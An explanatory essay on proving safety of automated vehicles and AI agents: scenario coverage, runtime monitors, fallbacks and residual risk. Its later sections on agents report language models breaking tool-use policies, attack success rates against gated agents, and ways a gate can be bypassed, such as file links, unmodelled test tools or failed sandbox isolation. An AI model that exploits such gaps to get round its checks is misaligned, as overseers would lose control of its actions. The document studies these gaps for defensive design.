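In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the highD recordings, using a neural network to sort scenes into categories. They found a trade-off between how well the categories separate the scenes and how much data it takes to call the catalogue complete. They object to predefined tags because these can't be used to detect unknown scenarios, but their own network can miss some too. Its input consists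 of vehicles' positions and speeds, so a mattress on the road can't produce a new category.

An amount of data can be sufficient only for a defined situation. *How Much Data is Enough?* (2017) studies car following with data from a project in Ann Arbor, Michigan, whose 2,842 vehicles had logged 34.9 million miles by April 2016. The researchers used a speed threshold to separate car following from traffic jams and stop-and-go driving, so an estimate of how much data is enough for car following wouldn't apply to a car in a queue.

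### Where a designer can prove coverage

In computer networks, by contrast, a designer can write down everything the participants may do. Ang, Pîrlea and Mathur (2026), in *Scenario Proofs for Verification of Distributed Protocols*, prove coverage for six protocols (fixed rules for exchanging messages), including Paxos, which lets computers agree on a value.

In the simplest example, computers arranged in a ring elect a leader. Each computer has a unique number. Its only two actions are sending its own number to the next computer and processing a number it has received. It passes on a number larger than its own and discards a smaller one. A computer that gets its own number back becomes the leader. The safety property is that there is never more than one leader.

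The designer describes typical runs in which one number at a time travels round the ring until a computer discards it or it returns to its sender. In a real run, several numbers travel at once and their steps can mix in many orders. But steps that involve different numbers don't affect each other, so the designer can swap them without changing the outcome. The *coverage obligation* is to prove that every possible run can be rearranged into one of the typical runs. If $\Pi$ is the set of runs the protocol allows and $S$ is the set of runs that the description stands for, including rearrangements, the proof has two parts:

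$$\text{Coverage:}\quad \Pi \subseteq S$$

$$\text{Correctness:}\quad \text{every possible run in } S \text{ ends in a safe state}$$

Together they prove that the protocol is safe, because a run stopped early is also a possible run. Coverage doesn't depend on the safety property, so the designer can reuse the coverage proof for other properties.

In the inclusion argument for a car, the claim that observed behaviour lies in $M$ is empirical. Here the corresponding claim is a theorem, because $\Pi$ is a mathematical definition in which the designer has listed every action and the conditions under which a computer may take it. The theorem doesn't cover a hacked computer that sends a false number, because that computer no longer follows the protocol.

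Nobody has such a definition of a pedestrian. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) uses six kinds of pedestrian on a simulated 99-metre road, including one that acts at random and one that starts to cross when the car comes within a set distance. A designer could prove that a scenario set covers everything these six can do, but the proof would apply only to pedestrians who follow those rules. A definition based on physical limits to running speed and acceleration would include almost every real pedestrian, but it would leave the car hardly any room to drive, as the earlier calculation for city streets showed.

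### Learning from accidents

Accident investigations can reveal behaviour that designers left out. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 20 m/s, the car was then more than 100 metres away, and it could have stopped in about 43 metres with a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s².

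The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the software's design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver looking at her phone instead of the road, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

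In the other case, in Phoenix in December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup truck backwards, at an angle across a turning lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup, and a second Waymo car hit it a few minutes later. Nobody was injured. Waymo recalled the software in February 2024 and said the unusual angle had led the cars to predict the pickup's motion wrongly.

The collisions are useful for checking a scenario set, although they don't refute a formal proof of the kind described here, because neither system rested on one. After reading about Tempe, a designer can look for any assumption that people cross only at marked places. The pickup shows how much the wording of an assumption matters. It satisfies "no vehicle moves backwards along its lane", because it was moving with the traffic, but it violates "every vehicle moves in the direction it faces".

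Accident reports can't replace the estimates from recordings, because they leave out the many encounters in which the same behaviour caused no harm. They also arrive late. The second Waymo car, which had the same software gap as the first, encountered the same pickup within minutes, but the company didn't begin installing its correction until 20 December and finished on 12 January.

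## Detecting that behaviour has left the set, and responding

Waymo's corrected software reached its cars weeks after the two collisions in Phoenix, but a monitor can respond within a fraction of a second. It compares each new measurement with the model while the car is driving, and if they disagree it can trigger a fallback, such as harder braking. An engineer who writes this check by hand may forget an assumption that the safety proof depends on, so it is better to derive the check from the proof.

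### Turning the proof into a check

ModelPlex is a method for doing this. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, explain it and extend it to imperfect sensors. The starting point is a finished proof of

$$A \rightarrow [\alpha^{*}]\,S$$

where $\alpha$ stands for one round of control and motion. The derivation then takes five steps:

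1. **Reduce the claim to one round.** The proof uses an invariant $J$ that implies $S$, so the monitor only has to examine one round at a time.
2. **Name the measurements.** Let $x$ stand for the measured values at the start of a round and $x^{+}$ for those at the end.
3. **Write the check in logic.** The formula is $\langle \alpha \rangle (x = x^{+})$. Square brackets make a claim about all runs of the model, while angle brackets claim only that at least one such run exists. The formula is true only if the model can produce the change from $x$ to $x^{+}$.
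4. **Reduce it to arithmetic.** A theorem prover removes the program from the formula piece by piece until only additions, comparisons and the like remain.
5. **Run it.** The car evaluates the arithmetic for each new pair of measurements.

Mitsch and Platzer illustrate the fourth step with a tiny program that either adds 1 to $a$ or sets $b$ to any number up to 3. The resulting check is

$$(a^{+} = a + 1 \wedge b^{+} = b) \;\vee\; (a^{+} = a \wedge b^{+} \le 3)$$

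If $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, a change to $a = 3$ passes because the program could have made it, but a change to $b = 4$ fails.

In the car-following model, the part of the check that covers the lead car's speed would look like this, with measurements $\tau$ seconds apart:

$$v - 8\tau \;\le\; v^{+} \;\le\; v + a_{\max}\tau$$

A drop from 20 to 19.3 m/s in a tenth of a second passes, and a drop to 19 m/s fails.

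The theorem behind ModelPlex guarantees that if $J$ was true before the round and the check succeeds, $J$ is still true afterwards. The car is therefore safe now and stays safe as long as its behaviour fits the model. As in the cruise-control study, a violation doesn't always mean danger. For example, a lead car that pulls away faster than $a_{\max}$ also fails the check.

Mitsch and Platzer reject monitoring the safety condition $S$ directly in physical systems. Ordinary software can stop when a condition fails and try something else, but a car can't go back in time. If the condition is a distance of at least one foot, a car approaching at 20 m/s won't violate it until long after its last chance to brake in time. The derived check reacts earlier because the invariant takes stopping distance into account.

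Most of the computation happens before the car sets off, leaving only arithmetic for runtime. Mitsch and Platzer report that deriving the monitor took about 4 seconds for a water tank and about half an hour for a robot with imperfect sensors. They object to computing reachable sets while the car drives, as online verification does, because the time this takes is hard to predict. Pek and colleagues measured 16 milliseconds, which suggests that it can be short enough.

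### Model, controller and prediction monitors

In his lecture slides, Platzer goes through the proved claim and says what a monitor can do about each part:

| Part of the claim | What the monitor checks | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial assumptions $A$ | measured values at the start, where sensors can measure them | leave the system switched off |
| Control decisions (*ctrl*) | each decision before it takes effect | replace the decision |
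| Physical motion (*plant*) | observed motion against the model | start the best available fallback |
| Safety condition $S$ | nothing useful | too late |

ModelPlex provides three kinds of monitor. A *model monitor* checks whether what happened in the last round is consistent with the model. A *controller monitor* checks whether the model allows the decision the software has just made. A *prediction monitor* checks whether the system will stay safe until the next cycle, when the monitors can intervene again.

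A bad decision is easier to handle because the command hasn't reached the brakes or the engine yet. The monitor can discard it and use a fallback command that the model allows. Mitsch and Platzer prove that this preserves the invariant if the car then moves as the model describes.

Their theorem about bad motion is much less useful in practice, because it describes what an instant fallback would have achieved. It assumes that the fallback starts from the last state that passed the check, before the violation began, and that all later motion follows the model. A real monitor can report that the lead car is braking too hard only after the car has done so for some time, and the car may well continue to brake too hard.

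### Imperfect sensors

The check so far requires exact values, but a speed reading is exact only to within some error $\Delta$. Mitsch and Platzer write $\hat y$ for the reading and $y$ for the true value, and extend $\alpha$ so that each round ends with a new reading. In simplified form, the check becomes

$$\exists\, y \in [\hat y - \Delta,\; \hat y + \Delta]:\quad \langle \alpha \rangle\,(\hat y = \hat y^{+})$$

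The check succeeds if at least one true value close to the first reading could have led to the second reading. In return, the designer must prove that the controller's decisions are safe for every possible true value within $\Delta$ of the reading, because the true value is unknown.

The monitor handles imperfect brakes in a similar way. The car can't measure its braking strength directly, so the monitor checks whether some strength in the allowed range could have produced the change in speed. Suppose the model allows 5.5 to 6.5 m/s² when the software commands 6. If the car slows from 20 to 15 m/s in one second, the check fails because that requires braking of 5 m/s², which is below the allowed range.

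A check that compares only successive readings can miss slow drift. If each reading has an error of at most $\Delta$, two readings of a constant speed may differ by up to $2\Delta$, so the check has to allow that much difference between every pair. In a simulated example, an aircraft measures an intruder's speed with an error of at most 0.1, and the model assumes that this speed is constant. The speed drifts for two steps without an alarm, and the monitor reports a violation only when the change in a single step exceeds 0.2.

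Mitsch and Platzer solve this with a *rolling estimator*, which keeps the range of true values that could explain all the readings so far. Suppose the readings are 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. Consecutive readings differ by only 0.15, so the pairwise check passes. But the first reading requires a speed between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second narrows this to between 0.55 and 0.6. The third requires at least 0.7, so no constant speed fits all three.

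Sensor error still leads to wrong verdicts. In simulations of the water tank, about 6 per cent of the steps that passed should have raised an alarm, and about 7 per cent of the sound steps raised a false one. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. The monitor also relies on the assumption that no reading is wrong by more than $\Delta$. If the radar doesn't detect the lead car, there is no reading to check.

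### A lead car that brakes harder than assumed

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 22 metres, the RSS minimum if the lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The lead driver brakes at 10 m/s². If the automated car responds as planned, it speeds up slightly for half a second and then brakes at 6 m/s². It would need a gap of 27 metres to avoid a collision, so it hits the stationary lead car at about 7.7 m/s, or 28 km/h.

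How soon can a monitor detect the breach if each speed reading may be wrong by 0.2 m/s in either direction? After $t$ seconds, the lead car has slowed by $10t$ where the model allows at most $8t$. The monitor has to tolerate a discrepancy of 0.4 m/s, because two readings can be wrong in opposite directions. If the readings happen to be exact, the breach shows when

$$10t - 8t > 0.4, \quad \text{that is, after } 0.2 \text{ seconds}$$

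In the worst case the errors mask another 0.4 m/s, and detection takes 0.4 seconds. The monitor also has to store earlier readings. At 20 readings per second, the lead car exceeds its limit by only 0.1 m/s between successive readings, so most pairs would pass a check that compared only each reading with the next.

Either way, the alarm comes before the automated car was due to start braking. The fallback is to brake as hard as possible. If the brakes and the road allow 8 m/s² from 0.5 seconds onwards, the car needs

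$$10.25 + \frac{21^2}{2 \cdot 8} - \frac{20^2}{2 \cdot 10} = 17.8 \text{ metres}$$

and stops with about 4 metres to spare. The detection delay does little harm here. The car could even start with the planned 6 m/s² and switch to 8 as late as 1.4 seconds after the lead car began to brake.

If the road limits the automated car's braking to 6 m/s², the monitor detects the breach just as early, but the car has no harder braking to switch to. It still needs a gap of 27.0 metres and crashes. This happens only if the automated car has less grip than the car in front, for instance on a wet patch. If both cars were limited to 6 m/s², a gap of 13.7 metres would be enough.

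### What the fallback assumes

Full braking therefore avoids the crash only if the road has enough grip, which the monitor hasn't checked. The designer can't add this fallback to the proof, because he assumed braking of 6 m/s² on the grounds that the car can't always brake harder. If he could guarantee 8 m/s², he could have used that figure from the start, and the scenario set would have included a lead car braking at 10 m/s². Full braking is still the right response, since it often works and has little downside, but nobody has proved that it will work.

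Like a fail-safe trajectory, any other fallback has to end somewhere safe. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, distinguish two safety properties. A robot has *passive safety* if it never collides while moving, so any collision happens because something runs into it after it has stopped. It may still stop where an approaching vehicle can no longer avoid it. *Passive friendly safety* requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop too.

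The stronger property requires more assumptions about uncontrolled actors. For passive safety, Mitsch and colleagues assume only an upper limit on obstacles' speed. For passive friendly safety, they also assume a lower limit on how hard obstacles can brake and an upper limit on their reaction time. A car that brakes hard on a motorway likewise relies on the driver behind to react in time.

The designer should therefore list the fallback's assumptions separately and check which may fail together with the main ones. For example, if a monitor detects weak brakes, a fallback that needs strong brakes is a poor choice, and steering onto the hard shoulder may be better.

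### A neural network with a monitor

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies these methods to a neural network that drives a simulated car on one lane of a motorway. At each step the network chooses to brake, accelerate or do neither. The paper proves that a car avoids collisions on trips of any length if its decisions pass a check on the gap and every car stays within its limits.

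Prebet and colleagues protected the network in two ways. One program replaced any unsafe decision with a fallback. The other, a *shield*, chose the safe action that the network ranked highest. The shield is meant to enforce the proved limits only while a model monitor confirms that the surroundings behave as modelled. In early experiments, the simulator differed from the model so often that this condition would have disabled the shield in most states. They therefore relaxed the monitor to check only whether the current state satisfied the invariant. They also had to loosen that check, because the simulator occasionally produced speeds below zero or above the maximum.

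When the lead car made emergency stops, the network on its own crashed in 99.6 per cent of 1,000 runs. With either form of protection, it never crashed. Every run started in a state from which the car could still avoid a collision. The network had learned to drive in a simulator where the cars ahead rarely brake hard, so it hadn't learned to allow for hard braking.

This is good evidence that the checks catch bad decisions by the controlled car. It does not show what happens when an uncontrolled actor leaves the set, because the lead car's emergency stops were within the model's limits. The relaxed monitor is also weaker at detecting such departures. It reports that the gap has become too short, but not that the lead car has exceeded its limit, and the proof that the next round is safe still depends on that limit.

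A monitor can sometimes be relaxed without weakening the guarantee. When the equations of motion have no exact solution, Mitsch and Platzer check only that the measured state stays inside regions that the safety proof used, and they prove that this is enough to preserve the invariant. Prebet and colleagues, by contrast, had to stop comparing motion with the model because the comparison kept failing.

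Some of the disagreement came from the simulator. In 221 simulated runs, the car crashed although it was braking as hard as it could, which the proof rules out. The simulator calculates motion in short time steps, and these crashes disappeared when the steps were shorter. A monitor can detect that the model and the observations disagree, but an engineer has to find out which is wrong. Prebet and colleagues consistently blamed the simulator, but acknowledge that this wouldn't always be justified.

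They also trained a second network with frequent emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs without a monitor. A verification tool then searched for states in which the network makes an unsafe choice, and simulations from those states produced 8,713 crashes with a braking lead car. A designer who had relied on the 1,000 runs might have left the monitor out.

### Graded confidence in the assumptions

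The monitors described so far give a yes-or-no answer, but the evidence often builds up gradually. A tenth of a second after the lead car starts braking at 10 m/s², exact readings would show that its speed had dropped by 1.0 m/s, while the model allows at most 0.8 m/s. Sensor error could explain the difference, so the monitor doesn't raise an alarm, although there is already some reason to doubt that the model still holds.

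*Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues) proposes estimating the probability that each assumption currently holds. If all the assumptions hold, the proof applies and the system is safe, so the probability that they all hold is a lower bound on the probability of safety. The true probability may be higher, since some violations are harmless.

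Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Its safety proof relies on six assumptions:

- **A1:** the vehicle is in a state from which the proof succeeded
- **A2:** it moves as the model says
- **A3:** the measured distance to an obstacle is accurate to within a bound
- **A4:** so are the measured distance and heading relative to the pipeline
- **A5:** the detector misses no obstacle
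- **A6:** the detector reports no obstacle that isn't there

Not all of these matter at the same time. If the detector reports no obstacle, A3 and A6 are irrelevant. If it reports one, A5 is. The condition for the proof to apply is then

$$(\text{none reported} \wedge A1 \wedge A2 \wedge A4 \wedge A5) \;\vee\; (\text{one reported} \wedge A1 \wedge A2 \wedge A3 \wedge A4 \wedge A6)$$

The formula printed in the paper has A5 and A6 the other way round, which contradicts its own explanation and is probably a slip.

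Leaving out irrelevant assumptions can raise the bound on safety considerably. Suppose the confidence in A3 is only 60 per cent, perhaps because the water is murky, and the confidence in each of the other five assumptions is 99 per cent. As with the contracts in ScenicProver, the chances of failure add up in the worst case. With all six assumptions included, the bound is $1 - 0.40 - 5 \times 0.01 = 55$ per cent. If the detector reports no obstacle, only four of the 99 per cent assumptions are relevant, and the bound is 96 per cent.

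Adding the chances of failure is cautious, but multiplying the confidences together would be wrong in general, because the failures may not be independent. Ruchkin and colleagues point out that one blurred sonar image can cause both a missed obstacle and a wrong distance. They plan to model such dependencies, which would give a tighter bound.

The proposal comes from a position paper without experimental results. It depends on well-calibrated estimates, so that assumptions rated at 99 per cent hold 99 per cent of the time, and calibration is hardest to check in unfamiliar conditions. It also leaves open how the vehicle should respond when confidence drops. The natural approach for a car is to take mild precautions early, such as easing off the accelerator when confidence falls to 70 per cent, and to save full braking for a clear breach.

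*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a learned component report "unknown" when its own assumptions fail. If the object detector in Tempe had done this, the rest of the software would at least have had a signal it could have used to slow the car.

### Keeping several models

When observations contradict the model, the car could also switch to a different one. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) describes a system that starts with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The models might differ in whether an obstacle stands still, moves in a straight line or weaves from side to side. At every step the system takes only actions that are safe under all the remaining models. It then drops any model that is inconsistent with what happened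 next, so it tends to have more actions to choose from as it learns.

Such a system provably never enters an unsafe state, provided one of the models is accurate and at least one action is always safe under all the remaining models. In a cruise control simulation where an unknown factor distorted the car's acceleration, the method caused no safety violations and avoided 204 more crashes over 1,000 training episodes than an earlier method based on a single model.

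The cruise-control factor stayed constant within each episode, so observations could soon rule out the wrong values, but they can't always rule out a wrong limit on a driver's behaviour. Suppose the candidates are "the lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s²" and "at no more than 10 m/s²". Braking harder than 8 m/s² would rule out the lower limit, but gentle braking can never rule out the higher one, because a car that could brake at 10 m/s² may not have done so yet. The automated car would have to keep the 27-metre gap indefinitely, as if it had started with the higher limit alone.

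The requirement for an accurate model is also serious. If observations refute every candidate model, the published algorithm, read literally, permits every action, because any action counts as safe under all the models in an empty set. The theorem excludes this case by assumption, but a designer should add a rule that triggers a fallback when no model is left.

### Calculating the remaining risk

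Suppose the proof is correct, so that harm can occur only when behaviour leaves the set. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which this happens, $q$ the share of breaches that the monitor detects in time, $h_u$ the probability of harm in an undetected breach, and $h_f$ the probability of harm when the fallback runs. The remaining risk is

$$R = \lambda\,\big[(1 - q)\,h_u + q\,h_f\big]$$

The following values are purely illustrative. If behaviour leaves the set once in 10,000 hours, the monitor detects 95 per cent of breaches, and the probabilities of harm are 0.1 without the fallback and 0.01 with it, then

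$$R = 10^{-4}\,(0.05 \times 0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.01) = 1.45 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per hour}$$

Without a monitor the risk would be $10 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, about seven times as high. The table shows how much further each improvement would reduce it:

| Change | Remaining risk per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $1.45 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Detect 99 per cent of breaches | $1.09 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Detect every breach | $1.00 \times 10^{-6}$ |
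| Halve the harm under the fallback | $0.975 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Halve the rate of leaving the set | $0.725 \times 10^{-6}$ |

With these figures, even a perfect monitor would reduce the risk less than halving the rate of breaches would. Almost two thirds of the remaining risk comes from breaches that the monitor detects but the fallback doesn't resolve, as on the wet patch. If the monitor detected only half of all breaches, the risk would be $5.5 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, and better detection would be the obvious priority.

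False alarms add to the total risk, because a fallback can do harm even when nothing was wrong. If the car brakes hard for no reason once in 1,000 hours, and one such stop in 1,000 causes a rear-end collision, that adds another $10^{-6}$ collisions per hour. A more sensitive monitor may therefore increase the overall risk.

The inputs are hard to measure. Confirming a breach rate of once in 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 hours of driving without a breach, by the same calculation as for rare scenario types. The share of breaches detected is even harder to measure, because someone has to find the ones that the monitor missed.

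The quantities also affect each other. Raising the lead car's assumed limit from 8 to 10 m/s² removes the mildest breaches, which full braking can often handle. The remaining breaches include lead cars running into a broken-down lorry, where the fallback is much less likely to help. Halving the rate of leaving the set this way would therefore reduce the risk by less than half.

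## Applying the method to AI agents

Some researchers want safety proofs for AI systems in general, not just for cars and aircraft. These systems include AI agents, in which a language model decides what to do and acts through software tools such as a file editor or an airline's booking system. Proofs about these agents don't involve braking distances, but they still require the designer to state what the tools, the users and everything else around the agent may do.

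### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* provides a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

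The world model takes the place of the scenario set. In the paper's driving example, it is a set of scenarios, with models of the car, other road users and the weather. The car also has monitors and a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions and has fewer safety rules to follow.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, but it can leave out the rest. Where feasible, it should also allow for more than could really happen. They rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no model, and the assumptions are hidden in the training data. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4, someone has proved that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 also has no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. A guarantee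 that a car will avoid collisions can't reach level 5, because a car surrounded by others has no absolutely safe action.

For people, they recommend the nondeterminism that Platzer uses for other drivers. They also show how to allow for a model that may be wrong. Suppose the chance of an error is at most $\epsilon$ at each step, given that the model has been right so far. If the verifier has proved the system safe for $n$ steps, it is safe in reality with probability at least

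$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this is 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. The formula is correct, but it needs a value for $\epsilon$, which is as hard to measure as the rate at which traffic leaves a scenario set. $\epsilon$ may also change, because an attacker, or an agent searching for any way to finish its task, can steer towards situations in which the model is wrong.

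### Is any model of the world complete enough?

Critics object that nobody can write such a model for the dangers that matter most. Proofs work on symbols, and biology has no complete set of rules to express that way. Even with the rules, someone would have to measure the starting conditions in enough detail. Engineers formally checked for internal bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but proved nothing about the landing itself.

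A machine that makes DNA to order is a good test of this objection because Dalrymple and colleagues describe two versions of the guarantee. In the first, the machine provably can't make certain pathogens. In the second, an AI system verifies for each sequence that the risk of harmful use stays below a bound, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. The critics point out that the second version requires predicting what an unknown virus would do inside a human body, when simulating one very simple cell for 20 minutes was a leading result in 2022. They are probably right about that version. The first version only requires comparing sequences with a list, so the objection largely doesn't apply to it, although a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list would pass.

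Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee. A model can also be correct without being precise. The car-following proof depends on a limit on how hard the lead car brakes, but not on predicting when the driver will brake.

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans against humanity would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because the picture might exist only in a form that no human can audit, and because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a proof has to cover every plan. Their last reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they could still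 be false.

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, an online post, argues for a narrower claim, that a car with reliable sensors and verified code that keeps to the RSS rules won't cause accidents. The post's author added the bracketed words after the computer scientist Tom Dietterich suggested in a comment that the field call itself "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measure its progress by how far it can shrink those assumptions. The term means safety that holds if the stated assumptions do. Edits to the text also added assumptions, including that no pedestrian jumps out away from a crosswalk or does anything else illegal. The claim may well not cover the case of Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing away from a crosswalk in Tempe.

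The new wording is an improvement because readers can now see which assumptions to doubt. Dietterich's measure needs some care, though, because a shorter list of assumptions doesn't always assume less. For example, the single assumption "All tools behave as documented" is much riskier than twenty specific ones.

Dietterich also thinks that nobody can prove safety in an open world, and the post's author agrees in general. The remaining dispute is over which settings are closed enough. A setting is closed if the designer can list every operation and everything each operation changes, as in the network protocols for which researchers have proved coverage. Streets and conversations are not closed in this sense. Friction limits how hard a car can brake, but nobody knows a comparable limit on what a paragraph of text can persuade someone to do. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI concede that chatbots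 are a poor use for their approach. Software interfaces are much closer to being closed, because programmers wrote the operations and a computer can enforce limits on them.

### ARIA's move towards software

*Safeguarded AI* is a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the programme originally aimed to show frontier AI working in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

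The programme has since changed course twice. It stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI systems and moved the £18 million set aside for that work to software tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

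Later, ARIA dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical processes and turned to cybersecurity. A call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited teams to build and verify security-critical components or to attack them. Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration, because power grids and water systems, which once sent data through dedicated wires, now send it over the open internet.

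This moves the work towards closed settings, though not as a concession to the critics. ARIA's stated reasons are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later goals. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it's too early to know how far its methods will extend beyond software.

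### An agent that may edit one folder

Suppose a company gives an agent two tools, one that reads files and one that writes to them. The agent is allowed to change only the files in folder $D$. A small program, the *gate*, receives every tool call before it runs and can block it.

| Actor | What the designer controls | What the model allows |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | its code | only what the code does |
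| Language model | none of its decisions | any call, with any file name and content |
| Read and write tools | their code, until someone updates it | reading changes nothing, writing changes only the named file |
| Users | none of their decisions | any request, including a malicious one |
| Other programs | usually very little | changes of their own, but none caused by files in $D$ |

The company chose the language model but can't enforce a decision rule on it, so the model isn't a controlled actor. The cautious choice is to assume the model may propose any action and to prove a safety property of the gate that checks its proposals, as researchers did with action envelopes for vehicles.

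Let $W(c)$ be the set of files that a call $c$ can change. The gate lets $c$ run only if $W(c) \subseteq D$. Write $F_n(p)$ for the contents of file $p$ after $n$ calls, leaving aside changes that other programs make on their own. For every file $p$ outside $D$,

$$W(c_{n+1}) \subseteq D \;\Rightarrow\; F_{n+1}(p) = F_n(p)$$

By induction, $F_n(p) = F_0(p)$ however many calls the agent makes. This holds for every request and every language model, regardless of the model's capability or behaviour, so the result is far more general than any bound on human drivers.

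The guarantee depends on $W$ being right. A folder can contain a link, an entry that looks like a file but leads to a file somewhere else. Writing to the link changes the other file, so the gate has to check where a name leads, not just how it is spelled. Another program could also replace a file with a link between the check and the write. The designer can prevent this by opening the file once, checking the opened file and writing only to that, or can add the assumption that no other program changes $D$ in the meantime.

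The last row of the table also depends on the unstated assumption that no other program runs what the agent writes in $D$. If a scheduled program runs every script it finds there, the agent can change files elsewhere by writing a script and waiting.

### How a new tool voids the proof

Now the company adds a tool called "run tests", which executes a program file and reports whether it works. The designer records that the tool changes no files, and the gate permits it for any file in $D$. The agent makes two calls:

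1. It writes a test program in $D$ that begins by clearing out old results, but with the wrong folder name.
2. It runs the test program, which deletes a folder outside $D$.

Both calls pass the gate. The theorem about reading and writing is still true, but this run isn't in the scenario set, because the model contains no call that executes a file. If the designer repeats the proof with the recorded effect, the proof will succeed again but still won't cover this run.

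A step outside the model can also invalidate the guarantee for later calls, because the induction holds only if every earlier step stayed within the model. With sufficient permissions, the test program could have altered the gate, and then even ordinary writes would no longer be covered.

If the designer correctly records that the tool may change any file the user's account can change, then $W(c)$ is no longer inside $D$ and the gate refuses every such call. To make the tool usable, the designer can run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where only $D$ is writable. The proof then works again, but it now also assumes that the sandbox isolates the tool. In 2026 several AI developers disclosed tests in which the assumed isolation from real systems did not hold.

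Unlike a car's fallback, a monitor could undo some actions by comparing the files outside $D$ before and after each call and restoring any that changed, but it couldn't take back an email. It is better for the gate to refuse any tool without an entry in the model, and for the designer to repeat the proof whenever someone adds or updates a tool.

### Recent systems that check tool calls

Language models often break written rules when nothing checks their tool calls. *NOMOS* (2026) found that 36.8 per cent of an unchecked agent's state-changing calls broke the policy, even on the more permissive of two readings of a rule about user confirmation. The paper proposes compiling the written policy into a gate that relies on real tool results and users' messages, never on the model's own claims.

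Other systems also generate the rules automatically. *VeriGuard* (2025) describes a system that writes policy code, proves that the code meets its stated constraints, and uses it to check each action. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translate prompts, tool descriptions and policy documents into formal rules. This saves a lot of work, but if the description of a "run tests" tool doesn't mention that it can delete files, a formally verified policy generated from it could have the same gap.

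Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote their policies in the theorem prover Lean, with help from a language model and corrections by hand. They proved that the gate allows a call only if the formal policy does. They tested five language models on customer-service tasks, and on a separate benchmark where attackers try to misuse the agent:

| Measure | Without the gate | With the gate |
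|---|---|---|
| Customer service: forbidden calls that ran and changed something | at least 33 | 0 |
| Customer service: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Attack benchmark: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Attack benchmark: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Attack benchmark: ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The customer-service result is encouraging because the small drop in completed tasks wasn't statistically significant. The attack figures overstate the benefit, though. In that benchmark the agent had permission to read records but not to change them, so most ordinary tasks that required a change failed, and part of the protection came from the agent doing less. Telecom is a fairer test because its ordinary tasks rarely need changes. There, the success rate on ordinary tasks stayed at about 75 per cent, while the success rate of direct attacks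 fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent.

Sankar and colleagues' gate also refuses calls to tools whose effects it can't determine, such as general shell commands, which is the right way to handle unmodelled tools. Such calls made up about 13 per cent of those it stopped during attacks. The guarantee still assumes that the gate receives accurate information about the environment and that every consequential call goes through the gate.

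The formal policy covers only part of the written one. A language model that judged the customer-service conversations against the written policy flagged 9.7 per cent of those run without the gate and 6.5 per cent of those run with it. The researchers found that some of the flagged cases involved rules they had never formalised and that others were the judge's mistakes.

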